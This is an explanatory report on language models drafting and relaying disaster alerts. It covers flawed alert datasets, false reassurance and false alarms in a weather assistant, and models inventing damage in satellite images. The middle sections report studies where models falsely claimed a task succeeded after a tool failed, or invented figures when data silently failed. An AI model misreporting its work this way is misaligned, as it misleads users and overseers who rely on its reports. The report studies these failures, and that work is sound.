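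The last column resembles what happened in Los Angeles, except that the real message told people to get ready, not to leave. Sending the same message to 100 times as many people multiplies the harm but saves nobody else, because the others were never in danger. Targeting alerts precisely can therefore matter more than improving the forecast.

The rule needs a small change if false alarms make people less likely to respond next time. If F is the future cost of one false alarm, warning is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C + (1 − p) × F, so the threshold for p is (C + F) / (L + F). If one more false alarm reduces sheltering in the next tornado by about 4%, F is about 4% of $1.2 million, or roughly $50,000, and the tornado threshold rises from 8% to 12%. The cry-wolf effect therefore justifies somewhat more caution before warning, but not waiting until a tornado is probable. Counting the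 trust that officials lose when they miss a tornado would lower the threshold again.

After 2011, American forecasters seem to have moved further than this. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70% by 2015, while the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%. Assuming one warning for each tornado that forecasters caught, that means about 68 fewer false alarms per 100 tornadoes, but 17 more tornadoes without a warning. About 20% of the warnings they stopped sending would have been right, well above the 8% or 12% in the example. On those numbers it was a bad trade. But an emergency manager told the newspaper that not all of the missed storms gave cause for concern. If they were mostly weak, L was smaller and the trade was better than it looks.

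Estimating p, C and L is difficult, and officials may reasonably disagree about how to value lives and lost time. Still, anyone who automates alerts sets a threshold, even if they never write it down. For example, a crime app that announces every apparent shooting in effect has a very low threshold.

### Does it matter if a machine wrote the alert?

People might trust an alert less because they know a machine wrote it, or they might respond differently to the machine's wording without knowing who wrote it. Studies of AI-written warnings often test only one of these effects, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict.

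*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China, in which participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. They trusted warnings most, and were most willing to protect themselves, when both sources agreed. When the sources disagreed, people tended to follow the more serious warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If this also holds in real emergencies, a chatbot's false reassurance would do less harm to people who have already seen the official alert, but an app that invents a danger could lead people to disregard official reassurance. The experiments treated AI as a separate source, so they don't show how people would respond to a county's own alert if a chatbot had helped write it.

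Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* is closer to that situation. Cheng's team surveyed the public and communication professionals in the United States and Britain, and found that clearly disclosing the use of AI in crisis messages increased trust, especially if the message also mentioned human oversight. Cheng's summary gives no figures for the increase, which may also depend on what people assumed beforehand. A note that a person checked the text could reassure someone who already suspected a chatbot wrote it, but might worry someone who had never considered that. Disclosure would also take up space in a 360-character alert that could be used for the location or the time.

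In February 2025, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin ran AI-generated and human-written advertisements about emergency preparedness on Facebook to compare them. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* reports that people often found the AI-generated messages more credible. Those messages also caused more concern, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, thinks the concern could be useful, because people who feel safe may not bother to prepare.

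This doesn't show that people trust AI more than officials in an emergency. The advertisements encouraged people to prepare for cold weather, and nobody had to decide within minutes whether to leave home. The university's article doesn't give the number of viewers or the size of the difference, or say whether viewers knew which messages came from AI. It describes the measures as clicks, comments and likes, which are a poor guide to whether people believed a message. More worryingly, a model's fluent style might make its wrong alerts as believable as its right ones, which the advertisements did not test.

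Tone can also affect how people see an openly artificial source. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication*, had 441 Black, Hispanic and white residents of Florida discuss hurricane preparations with chatbots based on GPT-4. The chatbots differed in how formal they were and whether they tailored their answers to the user's ethnic group. Both differences affected people's opinions of the chatbot, and those opinions predicted how prepared people felt and whether they intended to seek and share information. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a human adviser would have done better.

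None of these studies tests what happens after a machine makes a mistake. Researchers presented a design for such a test at a conference in Singapore in July 2025. They planned to show 420 people from a disaster-prone community a social media post ordering an evacuation before a hurricane. The post would name either a human or an AI as its source, and some people in each group would get the wrong address and route for the shelter. The researchers expected an AI's mistake to reduce trust more than a human's, but their abstract reports no results. They also chose an error that local people would easily recognise, so the experiment would measure how people respond to a mistake they notice, not how many would drive to the wrong shelter.

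## How does a language model produce a sensational or misleading alert?

A model can get an alert wrong in its tone, by provoking more emotion than the danger justifies, or in its advice, by telling people to do something useless or harmful. Either failure can occur without the other, so a calm alert may still send people to the wrong room. Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) studied both failures in *CrisiText*, using more than 400,000 warnings written by a language model, about three-quarters of them deliberately bad. Their experiments help explain where bad advice comes from, but they are less convincing on tone because the study treats the calmer message as better almost by definition.

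### Four versions of every warning

The researchers took natural hazards from FEMA's archive of alerts that agencies sent through IPAWS between 2012 and 2024, and attacks between 1970 and 2020 from the Global Terrorism Database. This gave them 17,771 scenarios of 13 types, ranging from 4,412 attacks to 70 volcanic eruptions. Most of the archived earthquake alerts were tests, so they had a model invent 100 earthquakes instead.

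GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, then turned each scenario into an ordered list of events, about six on average. When the description of an attack had little detail, the model sometimes made up steps to fill the gaps. The researchers kept the invented steps because their task did not require strictly factual reporting. That is reasonable for practice material, but in software that drafts real alerts, the same process would produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the source does not support.

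For every event, the model wrote a good message of up to 300 characters. It was given FEMA's advice on what to do in each kind of emergency and instructions on wording based on expert guidance from Sutton and Kuligowski. It also wrote three flawed versions: a sensational one with FEMA's advice, a calm one whose advice sounds sensible but is wrong in some way, and one with both faults. The 104,454 events therefore produced about 313,000 flawed messages.

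These fragments come from the four versions of a warning about rain-soaked ground in western Washington:

| Version | Tone | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | "saturated ground conditions" | "avoid driving unless absolutely necessary" |
| Bad tone | "grave danger" | "Move indoors during heavy rain" |
| Bad advice | "saturated ground conditions" | Get ready to drive away if a flood approaches |
| Both | "Saturated Ground Chaos!" | Soak up the water with towels |

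Only the towels are silly enough to notice at a glance. The advice to wait until you see a flood before driving off reads like ordinary safety advice, but someone who follows it may drive into the water. The "grave danger" version is badly written, but a reader who obeyed it would do much the same as a reader of the good version.

Even the good message, the first in a series, mentions only wet ground, although the original alert was about landslides, particularly near a bluff at Mukilteo. Later messages were supposed to cover the bluff.

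### How good the good messages are

Two crisis communication experts read 1,000 of the good messages, spread evenly across the types of emergency. They found wrong suggestions in five (0.5%) and made small corrections to another 38 (3.8%), such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". The size of these corrections, measured as the number of edits divided by the number of words (a score called HTER), averaged 0.11, or roughly one edit for every nine words. The experts also marked 19 hurricane and tornado messages that contained correct advice not found in FEMA's guidance. The model must have learned this advice in its original training.

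An error rate of 0.5% would still mean about 500 wrong messages in the whole collection, and the true rate may be higher. One scenario concerns a hurricane due to reach Morgan City and two other Louisiana towns within 36 hours, with a storm surge of 6 to 9 feet. The good message for its last event suggests sheltering in "an interior room or storm cellar". That would suit a tornado, but a person in a cellar could drown in a 6-foot surge. The model had been given FEMA's guidance, so supplying the right document does not guarantee that a model will use the right part of it.

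The same message names none of the three towns, although the model had instructions to always make the location clear. Gonella and colleagues print six good messages next to the output of other models, and none identifies its sender. The model had no instruction to include a source, and at the previous stage it had followed instructions that removed most dates and clock times. All six messages are therefore incomplete by the five-element standard that American researchers apply to phone alerts.

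These faults matter because the good messages served as the reference answers for everything that followed. In a heat scenario covering six counties in Nebraska and Iowa, the good message names no county. The best of the trained models wrote "in your area", while an untrained model listed all six counties. In this example at least, training seems to have taught the model to leave out the location.

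### Where the sensational tone comes from

A language model can write a sensational alert without being asked for one. Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, a list of events and asked for a short warning about the latest one. Without further guidance, it wrote very short messages that lacked information and contained alarming language. This is probably because much of the disaster text that models learn from is journalism, which has to hold its readers' attention. A model that predicts likely words will tend to write about a flood as a news site would.

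Adding the wording guidelines and FEMA's advice made the messages more complete, but they often still sounded like news reports. One list of events ended with minor flooding on the Pearl River near Columbia, Mississippi. The model wrote "Breaking News", named Rockport instead of Columbia, and said that the water was "threatening homes and roads", though nothing in the list supported that. The headline is the most noticeable of these faults but the least harmful. Naming the wrong town, for example, would lead a Columbia resident to conclude that the flood was somewhere else.

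The model also invented details in messages about attacks. The list described a bomb at a tax office in Aix-en-Provence in a single sentence that mentioned no street or casualties. The model placed the office on the Cours Mirabeau, the city's best-known avenue, and added that reports indicated "possible injuries". News stories about bombings usually contain such details.

Given the guidelines but no examples, the model also wrote messages that were too long. They averaged 391 characters, against a requested limit of 300, and the longest had 610. Because the researchers capped the model's output, one hurricane warning for the Florida coast breaks off at "stay away from w", presumably partway through the word "windows".

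Showing the model two finished examples cut the average length to about 300 characters and made the tone calmer. But the model still often wrote about an earlier event or summarised several, leaving out the newest information. Llama 3.1 8B is weak by the standards of late 2026. Current chatbots would probably keep to the character limit and the topic more reliably and be less inclined to write in a news style, though nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

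### What training changed

The researchers next trained the same model on the good messages (fine-tuning) and compared this with preference training. Preference training uses a good and a bad answer to the same request, and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. For preference training they used ORPO, which minimises L(SFT) + λ × L(OR). The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning penalty for failing to predict the good message. The second is a penalty that grows as the bad message becomes more likely relative to the good one, and λ sets its weight.

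They scored the results by similarity to the good messages, using four standard measures that run from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. BLEU looks for shared runs of up to four words and marks down texts that are too short. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context, so that "basement" can match "cellar". The table also gives the scores of the deliberately flawed messages, which the researchers measured for a later experiment:

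| Messages | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, with guidelines and two examples | 0.305 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.675 |
| Preference training | 0.394 | 0.168 | 0.144 | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.435 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.757 |
| Fine-tuning, with FEMA's advice and earlier messages | 0.453 | 0.223 | 0.213 | 0.774 |
| Flawed: sensational, correct advice | 0.346 | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.675 |
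| Flawed: calm, wrong advice | 0.359 | 0.168 | 0.141 | 0.695 |
| Flawed: both | 0.266 | 0.092 | 0.066 | 0.619 |

Fine-tuning did better than preference training on all four measures. When the researchers had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, compare pairs of messages from the two methods, it picked the preference-trained message about half the time (49–51% for tone and 51–55% for advice). Training the model on bad alerts as well as good ones therefore helped little or not at all.

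Including earlier messages from the same emergency helped, mainly by keeping the style consistent between updates. When the larger model chose the best of four fine-tuned versions, it picked the one with both earlier messages and FEMA's advice 27% of the time for tone and 28% for advice, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

The bottom half of the table is more worrying because, on every measure, calm messages with wrong advice are closer to the good messages than sensational messages with correct advice are. They also score higher than the untrained model's output, and on ROUGE-2 they tie with preference training. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o-mini wrote both the good and the flawed messages, so their phrasing is similar. A more basic problem is that word-matching can score the opposite advice above a correct paraphrase. If the reference is "Stay out of the cellar", then "Stay in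 the cellar" gets a ROUGE-1 score of about 0.67, and "Keep away from your basement" gets 0.

An agency that used scores like these to choose a drafting tool could pick one that writes better but gives worse advice. Other researchers have had similar trouble with automatic measures. A measure that Fadurudeen used caught only 4 of the 57 false reassurances found by hand labelling. *RESPONSE* (2025), an earlier set of test questions about natural disasters, is more relevant because it tests whether the recommended action is useful.

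### Advice for a danger the model has not seen

To find out what fine-tuning had taught the model, the researchers trained it on two kinds of emergency and tested it on a third. They used attacks, tornadoes and winter weather in turn as the test, with and without FEMA's advice in the prompt.

Most of the messages have two parts, one that announces the danger and one that says what to do. For an unfamiliar hazard, the announcements were about as close to the good messages without FEMA's advice as with it (a ROUGE-1 score of 0.51 either way). The advice scored much lower, at 0.249 without FEMA's text and 0.269 with it. Low overlap doesn't prove that the advice was wrong, since correct advice can use other words. But the larger model, with the FEMA text to compare against, saw a clear difference:

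| Hazard left out of training | Preferred the version with FEMA's advice | Perplexity of FEMA's advice before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 74% | 8.3 |
| Tornado | 63% | 6.7 |
| Winter weather | 71% | 9.1 |

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A score of 7 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each next word as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. FEMA's tornado advice was the least unexpected of the three hazard texts, so the model probably knew much of it already and gained less from seeing it. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just three hazards and the pattern isn't perfect. FEMA's text helped most with attacks, even though its winter weather advice was the most unexpected.

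This experiment gives the best available account of how a well-behaved model produces bad advice. The model learns the form of a warning from its examples, including that an instruction follows the announcement. If it has no good information about the hazard, it still writes an instruction in the same confident style, based on what it has learned about similar dangers. A small town that fine-tuned a model on its own flood and snow alerts might get excellent alerts for floods and snow, but a fluent, badly mistaken one the first time a chemical tank leaked.

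Fine-tuning on first-aid answers also taught a model style better than content. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a Google model small enough to run on a phone, on a collection of 5,550 first-aid questions and answers. Its answers shrank from 134 words to 43 on average, almost exactly the length of those in the collection. Their quality, as rated by four large models, rose from 1.26 to only 2.34 out of 5. At least one of the four still found a dangerous instruction in 9 of the 41 test answers, down from 16. The training text rarely contained some of the details the test required. For example, only three of 4,441 training answers mentioned the ratio of 30 chest compressions to 2 breaths.

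### Why wrong advice is harder to spot

Wrong advice is harder to catch than sensational wording because it looks just like correct advice. A reviewer who knows nothing about landslides can see that "Saturated Ground Chaos!" is overwritten. To reject advice to shelter from a hurricane in a storm cellar, the reviewer has to know that a storm surge can flood the cellar, remember that this hurricane will bring a surge, and question advice that would be fine in another alert. Readers also have less reason to check a calm, specific message than a shrill one, which a frightened reader may distrust and try to confirm.

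The researchers tested whether people could tell the good messages from the flawed ones. They showed 30 pairs to crowdworkers, four for each pair, and had two experts judge 50 messages each. For each pair, people chose the message with the better tone and the one with the better advice. The larger Llama model did the same task, and the table shows how often each picked the good message:

| Compared with | People, on tone | People, on advice | Model, on tone | Model, on advice |
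|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational, correct advice | 96.5% | 80.2% | 99.0% | 73.7% |
| Calm, wrong advice | 86.8% | 93.2% | 89.0% | 95.7% |
| Both flaws | 98.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |

People and the model agreed on 83% of choices. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.65, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

People avoided the wrong advice 93% of the time, but they had FEMA's instructions at the top of the form and a correct message beside the wrong one. An emergency manager checking a single draft may have neither, so wrong advice may be harder to spot in practice than it was in this test. All but six of the pairs came from attacks, and those six came from hurricanes, so the test covers few of the 13 types of emergency.

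The 80.2% is more informative because both messages in those pairs used FEMA's advice. If people had judged the advice alone, they might have split about evenly, but four times out of five they thought the calm message gave better advice. Some of the calm messages may have picked more suitable tips, but a sober style also seems likely to make advice look sounder than it is. If so, a tool that improves a draft's tone without correcting a mistake in it makes the mistake harder to find.

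### Repairing a bad draft

The researchers also trained a model to edit flawed messages into good ones. Its edits brought all three kinds of flawed message closer to the reference messages, as measured by ROUGE-1, which scores word overlap. The score rose from 0.266 to 0.380 for messages with both faults, from 0.346 to 0.388 for sensational ones, and from 0.359 to 0.405 for those with wrong advice. A model without this training lowered the score for the last two kinds. When the larger Llama model chose between an edited message and the three flawed versions, it picked the edited one 94% of the time for tone and 85% for advice.

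These results are weaker than they sound because the editor received only the flawed message, without the list of events or FEMA's guidance. It could safely remove "chaos", but to correct the advice it had to rely on what it had learned in training. If a draft left out a street name, the editor could only omit it again or guess. The four fine-tuned versions that wrote new messages from the events came closer to the references (0.431 or more) than any of the editor's repairs did. Gonella and colleagues also tested the editor only on bad drafts, so there is no evidence on how often it would spoil a good one.

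Having a model check its own advice worked no better in first aid. Salvi and colleagues had their model label each of its answers safe or unsafe, and replaced those labelled unsafe with a fixed, cautious message. The average score hardly changed, and at least one of the four rating models flagged a dangerous instruction in nine answers, as before. The number of answers flagged by all four fell from four to two, which is encouraging but could easily be chance. A 2-billion-parameter model is a weak checker, and a larger one with access to the official guidance might do much better.

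### When calm wording is the mistake

The instructions for the good messages banned words that might cause panic, including "dangerous", "extreme", "terrorist" and the type of weapon. The model did not always comply, and one good message included the phrase "dangerous smoke". The ban conflicts with guidance that the researchers cite and summarize as finding that words describing the seriousness of an event increase people's sense of urgency. In related advice published in 2018, NIST, the US standards institute where Kuligowski worked, recommended phrases such as "imminent danger", "urgent" and "critical".

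Banning "extreme" makes sense for an ordinary thunderstorm, where the word would be sensational, but the researchers applied the same list of forbidden words to every hazard. They selected their alerts partly by an official severity rating, which can be extreme, severe or moderate, and then barred the model from using the name of the highest rating. A resident may not be able to tell a moderate event from an extreme one if the messages about both use the same even tone.

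In the Louisiana example, the events included "life-threatening inundation", a surge of 6 to 9 feet and winds that might exceed 110 miles an hour. The good message for the last event says that immediate action is essential "to reduce risks from wind and storm surge", but it omits the height of the water, the speed of the wind and the fact that people could die. A sentence such as "A surge of 6 to 9 feet could drown people in low-lying parts of Morgan City" contains none of the words that the instructions named, but it is more frightening than the good message because it gives the height of the surge and says that people could drown.

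Alerts about attacks have a similar problem. For the bomb at a tax office in Aix-en-Provence, the best fine-tuned model generated an alert that described "an incident" and instructed people nearby to "move calmly to safety". The same words could describe a burst pipe. Knowing the type of weapon also helps people decide what to do, because locking the door makes sense against a gunman in the street but not beside a suspected second bomb.

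The ratings can't tell us whether the calm wording was a good idea. For tone, the researchers asked crowdworkers for the clearest message with the most appropriate terminology, "while inducing the least amount of panic", so a message that alarmed people for good reason would score lower. Nobody measured whether or how soon readers would act, which would have been more useful to know because warnings rarely cause panic in the strict sense. The researchers acknowledge that they did little to analyse factual accuracy or the harm that misleading messages could do, and they say that tools built on their data should assist experts and not replace them.

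Evidence from tornado warnings suggests that stronger wording often helps, within limits. American forecasters began testing more descriptive tornado warnings in April 2012 because people tended to wait for confirmation before sheltering, according to EARTH Magazine. *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings on Shelter in Place* (Casteel, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which students played a factory manager. They were more likely to close the plant and shelter the workers after reading what the tornado could do.

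In *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues report two surveys of people in tornado-prone areas. Describing worse consequences made people more likely to say they would protect themselves, but only up to a point. Beyond that, more people said they would leave home for somewhere they thought safer, and fewer said they would shelter where they were. Leaving can be the more dangerous choice when a tornado is minutes away. The tone of a warning can therefore change which advice people follow. If a model strengthens the description of a storm, it should also make the instruction to stay indoors more prominent.

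In these studies, people said what they would do. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment during real weather, in which describing the impacts changed behaviour no more than a standard warning did. People responded more when there was less time between the warning and the weather. A field experiment is better evidence than a survey, and this one is a reason not to expect too much from wording alone.

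Findings on hurricane warnings are mixed. *Understanding public hurricane evacuation decisions and responses to forecast and warning messages*, a survey in Miami-Dade County, found that people who read about the extreme impacts of a storm surge were more inclined to evacuate. *Is storm surge scary?* randomly assigned 1,716 residents of coasts affected by Hurricane Sandy to different combinations of messages about a hypothetical hurricane. Some messages described the hazard, some described its impacts, and some were meant to frighten. Sea Grant, a US coastal research programme, says in its summary of the study that scare messages may lead some people to dismiss the warning as illegitimate, and that worry may motivate some people better than fear.

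Frightening language may be worth the risk when people already think a storm is minor. In *Fear Language in a Warning Is Beneficial to Risk Perception*, an experiment on hurricane warnings, such language had the most effect when a hurricane was weakening. A storm that drops from category 3 to category 1 can still push a deadly surge ashore, so a reassuring update about falling wind speeds can be accurate and still mislead people.

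Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, made its warnings more urgent after the tsunami of March 2011. Fortune (2016) reports that critics thought its measured delivery had led some people to take the danger less seriously. When another tsunami warning came in November 2016, the announcers spoke urgently and the screen flashed "Tsunami! Run!" in red. Takabe compared broadcasts from before and after 2011 and describes the same change to large, simple commands. *How the Evacuation Announcement “Imasugu nigeru koto!” Was Perceived* (Nakajima, 2024) reports that NHK's announcers took a similar tone after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024. The Japanese phrase means "you must get away right now".

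Some of the places where people had been told to gather were too low, so the criticism of NHK doesn't prove that a calm voice caused deaths in 2011. But "Tsunami! Run!" is a hard case for any rule that treats alarming language as a defect, because it is as short and alarming as a tabloid headline and yet correct on a beach after a large earthquake.

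## How often do language models report danger that is absent, or calm when an alert is active?

A model can also be wrong about whether there is any danger. How often this happens depends largely on whether the model is given official alerts and on what its instructions say about days without any. In the most direct test so far, a model that could not see alerts gave false reassurance in 38% of cases with an active alert. With alert data, it never gave false reassurance, but when its instructions didn't cover days without alerts, it raised at least a mild alarm in 28 of 32 places that had no alert. The test was small and included no hurricane or tornado warnings.

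### Replaying real alerts

Fadurudeen built Stormwise, an assistant that gives advice on preparing for severe weather, and tried it in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. A version without access to alerts reported that none were active, although the National Weather Service had issued two. To find out how common this was, Fadurudeen recorded alerts and weather conditions in 61 American cities and six foreign ones over four days in October 2026, then fed the recordings to the assistant as if they were live. This gave 117 cases: 69 with an active alert, 32 American cases without one, and 16 from the foreign cities, which the National Weather Service doesn't cover.

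The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, normally had to fill in a form with a main concern, a severity rating from "none" to "extreme", a list of steps and its reasoning. Fadurudeen ran every case through five versions of the assistant:

| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm with no alert | Alarm rated moderate or higher with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the assistant's normal instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
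| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 1 of 32 (3.1%) |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |
| No alerts, and an instruction to say so | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 (100%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |
| Only the question of how to prepare in a given city | 0 of 69 | No rating | No rating |

In every case in the last row, the model asked what the user was preparing for and gave no advice, so the zero is not a success.

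All 57 false reassurances were implicit. The model described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, whereas Grok had explicitly told people that Hawaii's tsunami warning was over. Among the other answers from the version with no alerts and neutral instructions, 19 dealt with the wrong hazard and seven played the danger down. Only 17 of the 69 answers responded properly to the real hazard, compared with 65 when the model had alerts and the same instructions.

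The gap between 26 false reassurances and none is far too large to be chance, but the zero for the complete assistant is less certain. Fadurudeen labelled all 342 answers alone, and had entered the assistant in a competition with prize money. A first pass with yes-or-no labels found false reassurance in six of the complete assistant's 66 answers (9.1%). Fadurudeen then wrote a stricter scheme with seven categories, which counted an answer as false reassurance only if it denied the alert or the hazard, and the six fell to zero. The paper discloses this, and the new scheme also added four cases that the first pass had missed. Under the final labels, none of the complete assistant's answers denied an alert or a hazard, but three played an alert down and four addressed the wrong hazard.

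The alerts were also fairly mild. Twenty-one were coastal, 11 concerned air quality, and none was officially rated "extreme". The recording computer was in sleep mode for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. After merging repeated records of the same event, Fadurudeen had only 59 independent events, all from one season and tested on one model.

A much larger test, using news questions, also found that live data matters. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published that day. In a comparison of chatbots with and without web search, accuracy was 89–97% with it and 51–61% without. Failure to find the right source caused more than 70% of the errors. The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false premise, and the most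 vulnerable one accepted the premise 64% of the time. The same could happen when someone asks whether to go home "now that the warning is over" while it is still active. But BBC stories are easy to find online and don't expire in half an hour, so these results are weak evidence of how well a chatbot would find a current tornado warning.

### Telling the model to admit what it can't see

Fadurudeen tested an instruction telling a model with no alert data to say so and point people to official sources. With the instruction, 12 of 69 answers disclosed the missing data, compared with none without it. But 31 still described calm conditions or no immediate threat, five more than without the instruction. The increase could easily be chance (p = 0.40), though there is no sign that the instruction reduced such answers. An answer that both disclosed the missing data and reassured the user counted only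 as disclosure, so 31 may be an undercount.

A 16-case pilot gave the opposite impression, because the instruction seemed to eliminate false reassurance. Automatic word matching also showed a large improvement, from 21.7% to 5.8%, but it missed most false reassurances.

Similar instructions have worked better elsewhere. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example when a web page timed out or an attachment was missing. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of answers. An instruction to be open about failures cut the rate to 9.3%, and requiring separate entries for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut it to 0.8%.

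Fadurudeen has no firm explanation for the contrast. One likely reason is that the models in those tasks received an error message, while the weather model received no alerts and no sign that anything was missing. Experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) support this explanation. Models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked, so some of their correct reports were probably luck.

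An empty result is particularly easy to misread. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on commercial data services that returned results with no error message when they did not recognize part of a request. The models noticed the failure in 12% of cases, told the user that nothing existed in 41%, and invented a figure in another 12%. The researchers work with the company Monid and ran the tests through its platform. They chose services known to fail in this way, so the rates don't describe data services in general. But an alert lookup that uses the wrong county code could fail similarly, returning the same empty list as a lookup for a county with no active alerts.

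### One sentence about quiet days

The assistant's normal instructions include a sentence telling the model to say so plainly and briefly if there are no active alerts, and not to invent urgency. Fadurudeen registered a prediction about this sentence in advance and tested it separately. Adding the sentence to the neutral instructions reduced the number of quiet places with some alarm from 28 of 32 to 10 of 32 (31.3%). Removing it from the normal instructions raised the number only from none to one. The sentence clearly helps when the instructions are sparse, but something else in the normal instructions can prevent most false alarms without it, and the experiment doesn't show what.

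The 87.5% figure is probably less serious than it sounds. Of the 28 alarms, 27 were rated "minor", which could mean no more than sensible advice about a windy afternoon. Fadurudeen also counted alarms by their severity rating but judged false reassurance by the wording, so an answer could say there was no immediate threat and still count as an alarm.

The stricter threshold, which counts only ratings of moderate or higher, better indicates how often a user might act unnecessarily. By that measure, the model with alerts and neutral instructions raised one false alarm in 32 cases, while the model without alerts raised 15. Alert data therefore reduced both kinds of error, although its effect on false alarms is barely visible at the looser threshold.

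### A thousand questions about the weather

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about the weather, and 50 of them are in places under an alert. With alert data and neutral instructions, the model would raise some alarm for 87.5% of the other 950, or about 831 false alarms. Even if it also warned all 50 people under an alert, only 50 of 881 alarms would be real, or just under 6%.

The same calculation for other versions gives very different results:

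| Version | Alarms counted | False alarms among 950 people | Largest possible share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, neutral instructions | Any | 831 | 6% |
| The same, plus the sentence about quiet days | Any | 297 | 14% |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | Moderate or higher | 445 | 10% |
| Alerts, neutral instructions | Moderate or higher | 30 | 63% |

The last column is a maximum because it assumes the model alarms everyone under an alert. That assumption is especially generous for the two rows that count only ratings of moderate or higher, since some real alerts are minor.

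Even a small error rate for quiet places produces many false alarms in this example, because quiet places greatly outnumber places under an alert. The figure of 50 in 1,000 is invented, and the real share under an alert could be higher because people ask about the weather more when the sky looks threatening. If half of the 1,000 were under an alert, up to 53% of the alarms in the first row would be real, even with the same model.

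The complete assistant raised no false alarms in 32 cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 11%. At that rate, it would raise roughly 100 false alarms among the 950 people. That many might make people ignore the assistant, but the evidence for such a cry-wolf effect is mixed.

### Test messages and missing answers

Some errors come from the alert data rather than the model. The National Weather Service regularly sends test messages with the status "Test". All ten tsunami cases in an early version of Fadurudeen's collection turned out to be tests, which Fadurudeen noticed only because one of the model's answers identified the alert as a test. Stormwise doesn't check the status either, so it could present a test as a real tsunami warning. Unlike the errors in the table, which affect scattered individuals, a single test message could produce the same false warning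 for everyone along a coast who asks.

The complete assistant also failed to return any guidance in three of the 69 alert cases, one in Phoenix and two in Los Angeles. The model probably reached its output length limit, because the same cases used nearly the whole allowance when Fadurudeen reran them. These failures occur in the more complicated situations and leave the user without help, although they are neither false reassurance nor false alarms.

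### How a place name creates damage

Stormwise needs its user's location, but in a different task, naming the location made models report damage that wasn't there. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, showed 27 models satellite and other aerial images from 43 disasters and asked whether the images showed buildings damaged by a disaster. The study concerns damage reports rather than alerts, but these reports can influence where rescuers go.

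The researchers had images of each area before the disaster, with every building intact, and after it, with visible damage. They kept the image and the question the same and changed one sentence, which could name a place but never mentioned a disaster. For example, a model correctly reported no damage in a picture of the port of Beirut taken before the explosion of August 2020, but reported damage in the same picture when the request named the port.

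The averages for all 27 models show that a name can cause errors in either direction:

| What the request named | False damage reports on intact buildings | Real damage detected |
|---|---|---|
| No place | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place shown | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| The place shown and the date of its disaster | 21.6% | 77% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Models given the true place and date were more likely to report damage, whether or not there was any. They missed more real damage when given the name of a place without a famous disaster, an error closer to false reassurance.

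The models differed widely from these averages. Claude Haiku 5.5's share of false reports was 1.2% without a name and 1.6% with the place and date, while GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 22.2% to 54.4%. An agency could therefore avoid many false reports by choosing a different model, although Claude Haiku 5.5 also missed nearly 40% of the real damage when it had the place and date.

Showing models an intact area both before and after the disaster let them check that nothing had changed, but it didn't prevent false reports. Naming the place raised the rate of false reports by 16.9 percentage points when models saw both images, compared with 5.6 points when they saw only the later one.

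### Memory outweighs the picture

A place name probably sways a model's answer by bringing up what the model has learned about a disaster there. The researchers removed the picture and asked whether a new image of the place, on the date of its disaster, would probably show damage. Models said yes 80.3% of the time. Showing them a real picture of intact buildings lowered the figure to 23.9%. When shown a plain grey image, models reported damage in 9.2% of answers if given the place and date, and in 0.8% if not.

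The best evidence comes from disasters that models did not recognise. Chen and colleagues tested open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public, on four events from 2025 and 2026. Adding the place and date of an unfamiliar disaster to pictures did not increase false reports, which went from 5.9% to 3.6%. Adding the places and dates of five famous disasters to the same pictures raised false reports to 23.7%. The effect was larger for disasters that the models knew more about.

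In ten open-weight models, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal numbers could distinguish damaged from intact areas equally well with and without the place and date. When the researchers blocked the models from using the place and date while processing the question, the rate of false reports fell from 32.8% to 11.3% in the nine models where the place and date had increased it. That is slightly below the 13.6% for requests that named no place. The models had usable evidence from the picture but gave too much weight to what they had memorized. It is unknown whether closed models work the same way, because outsiders can't inspect them.

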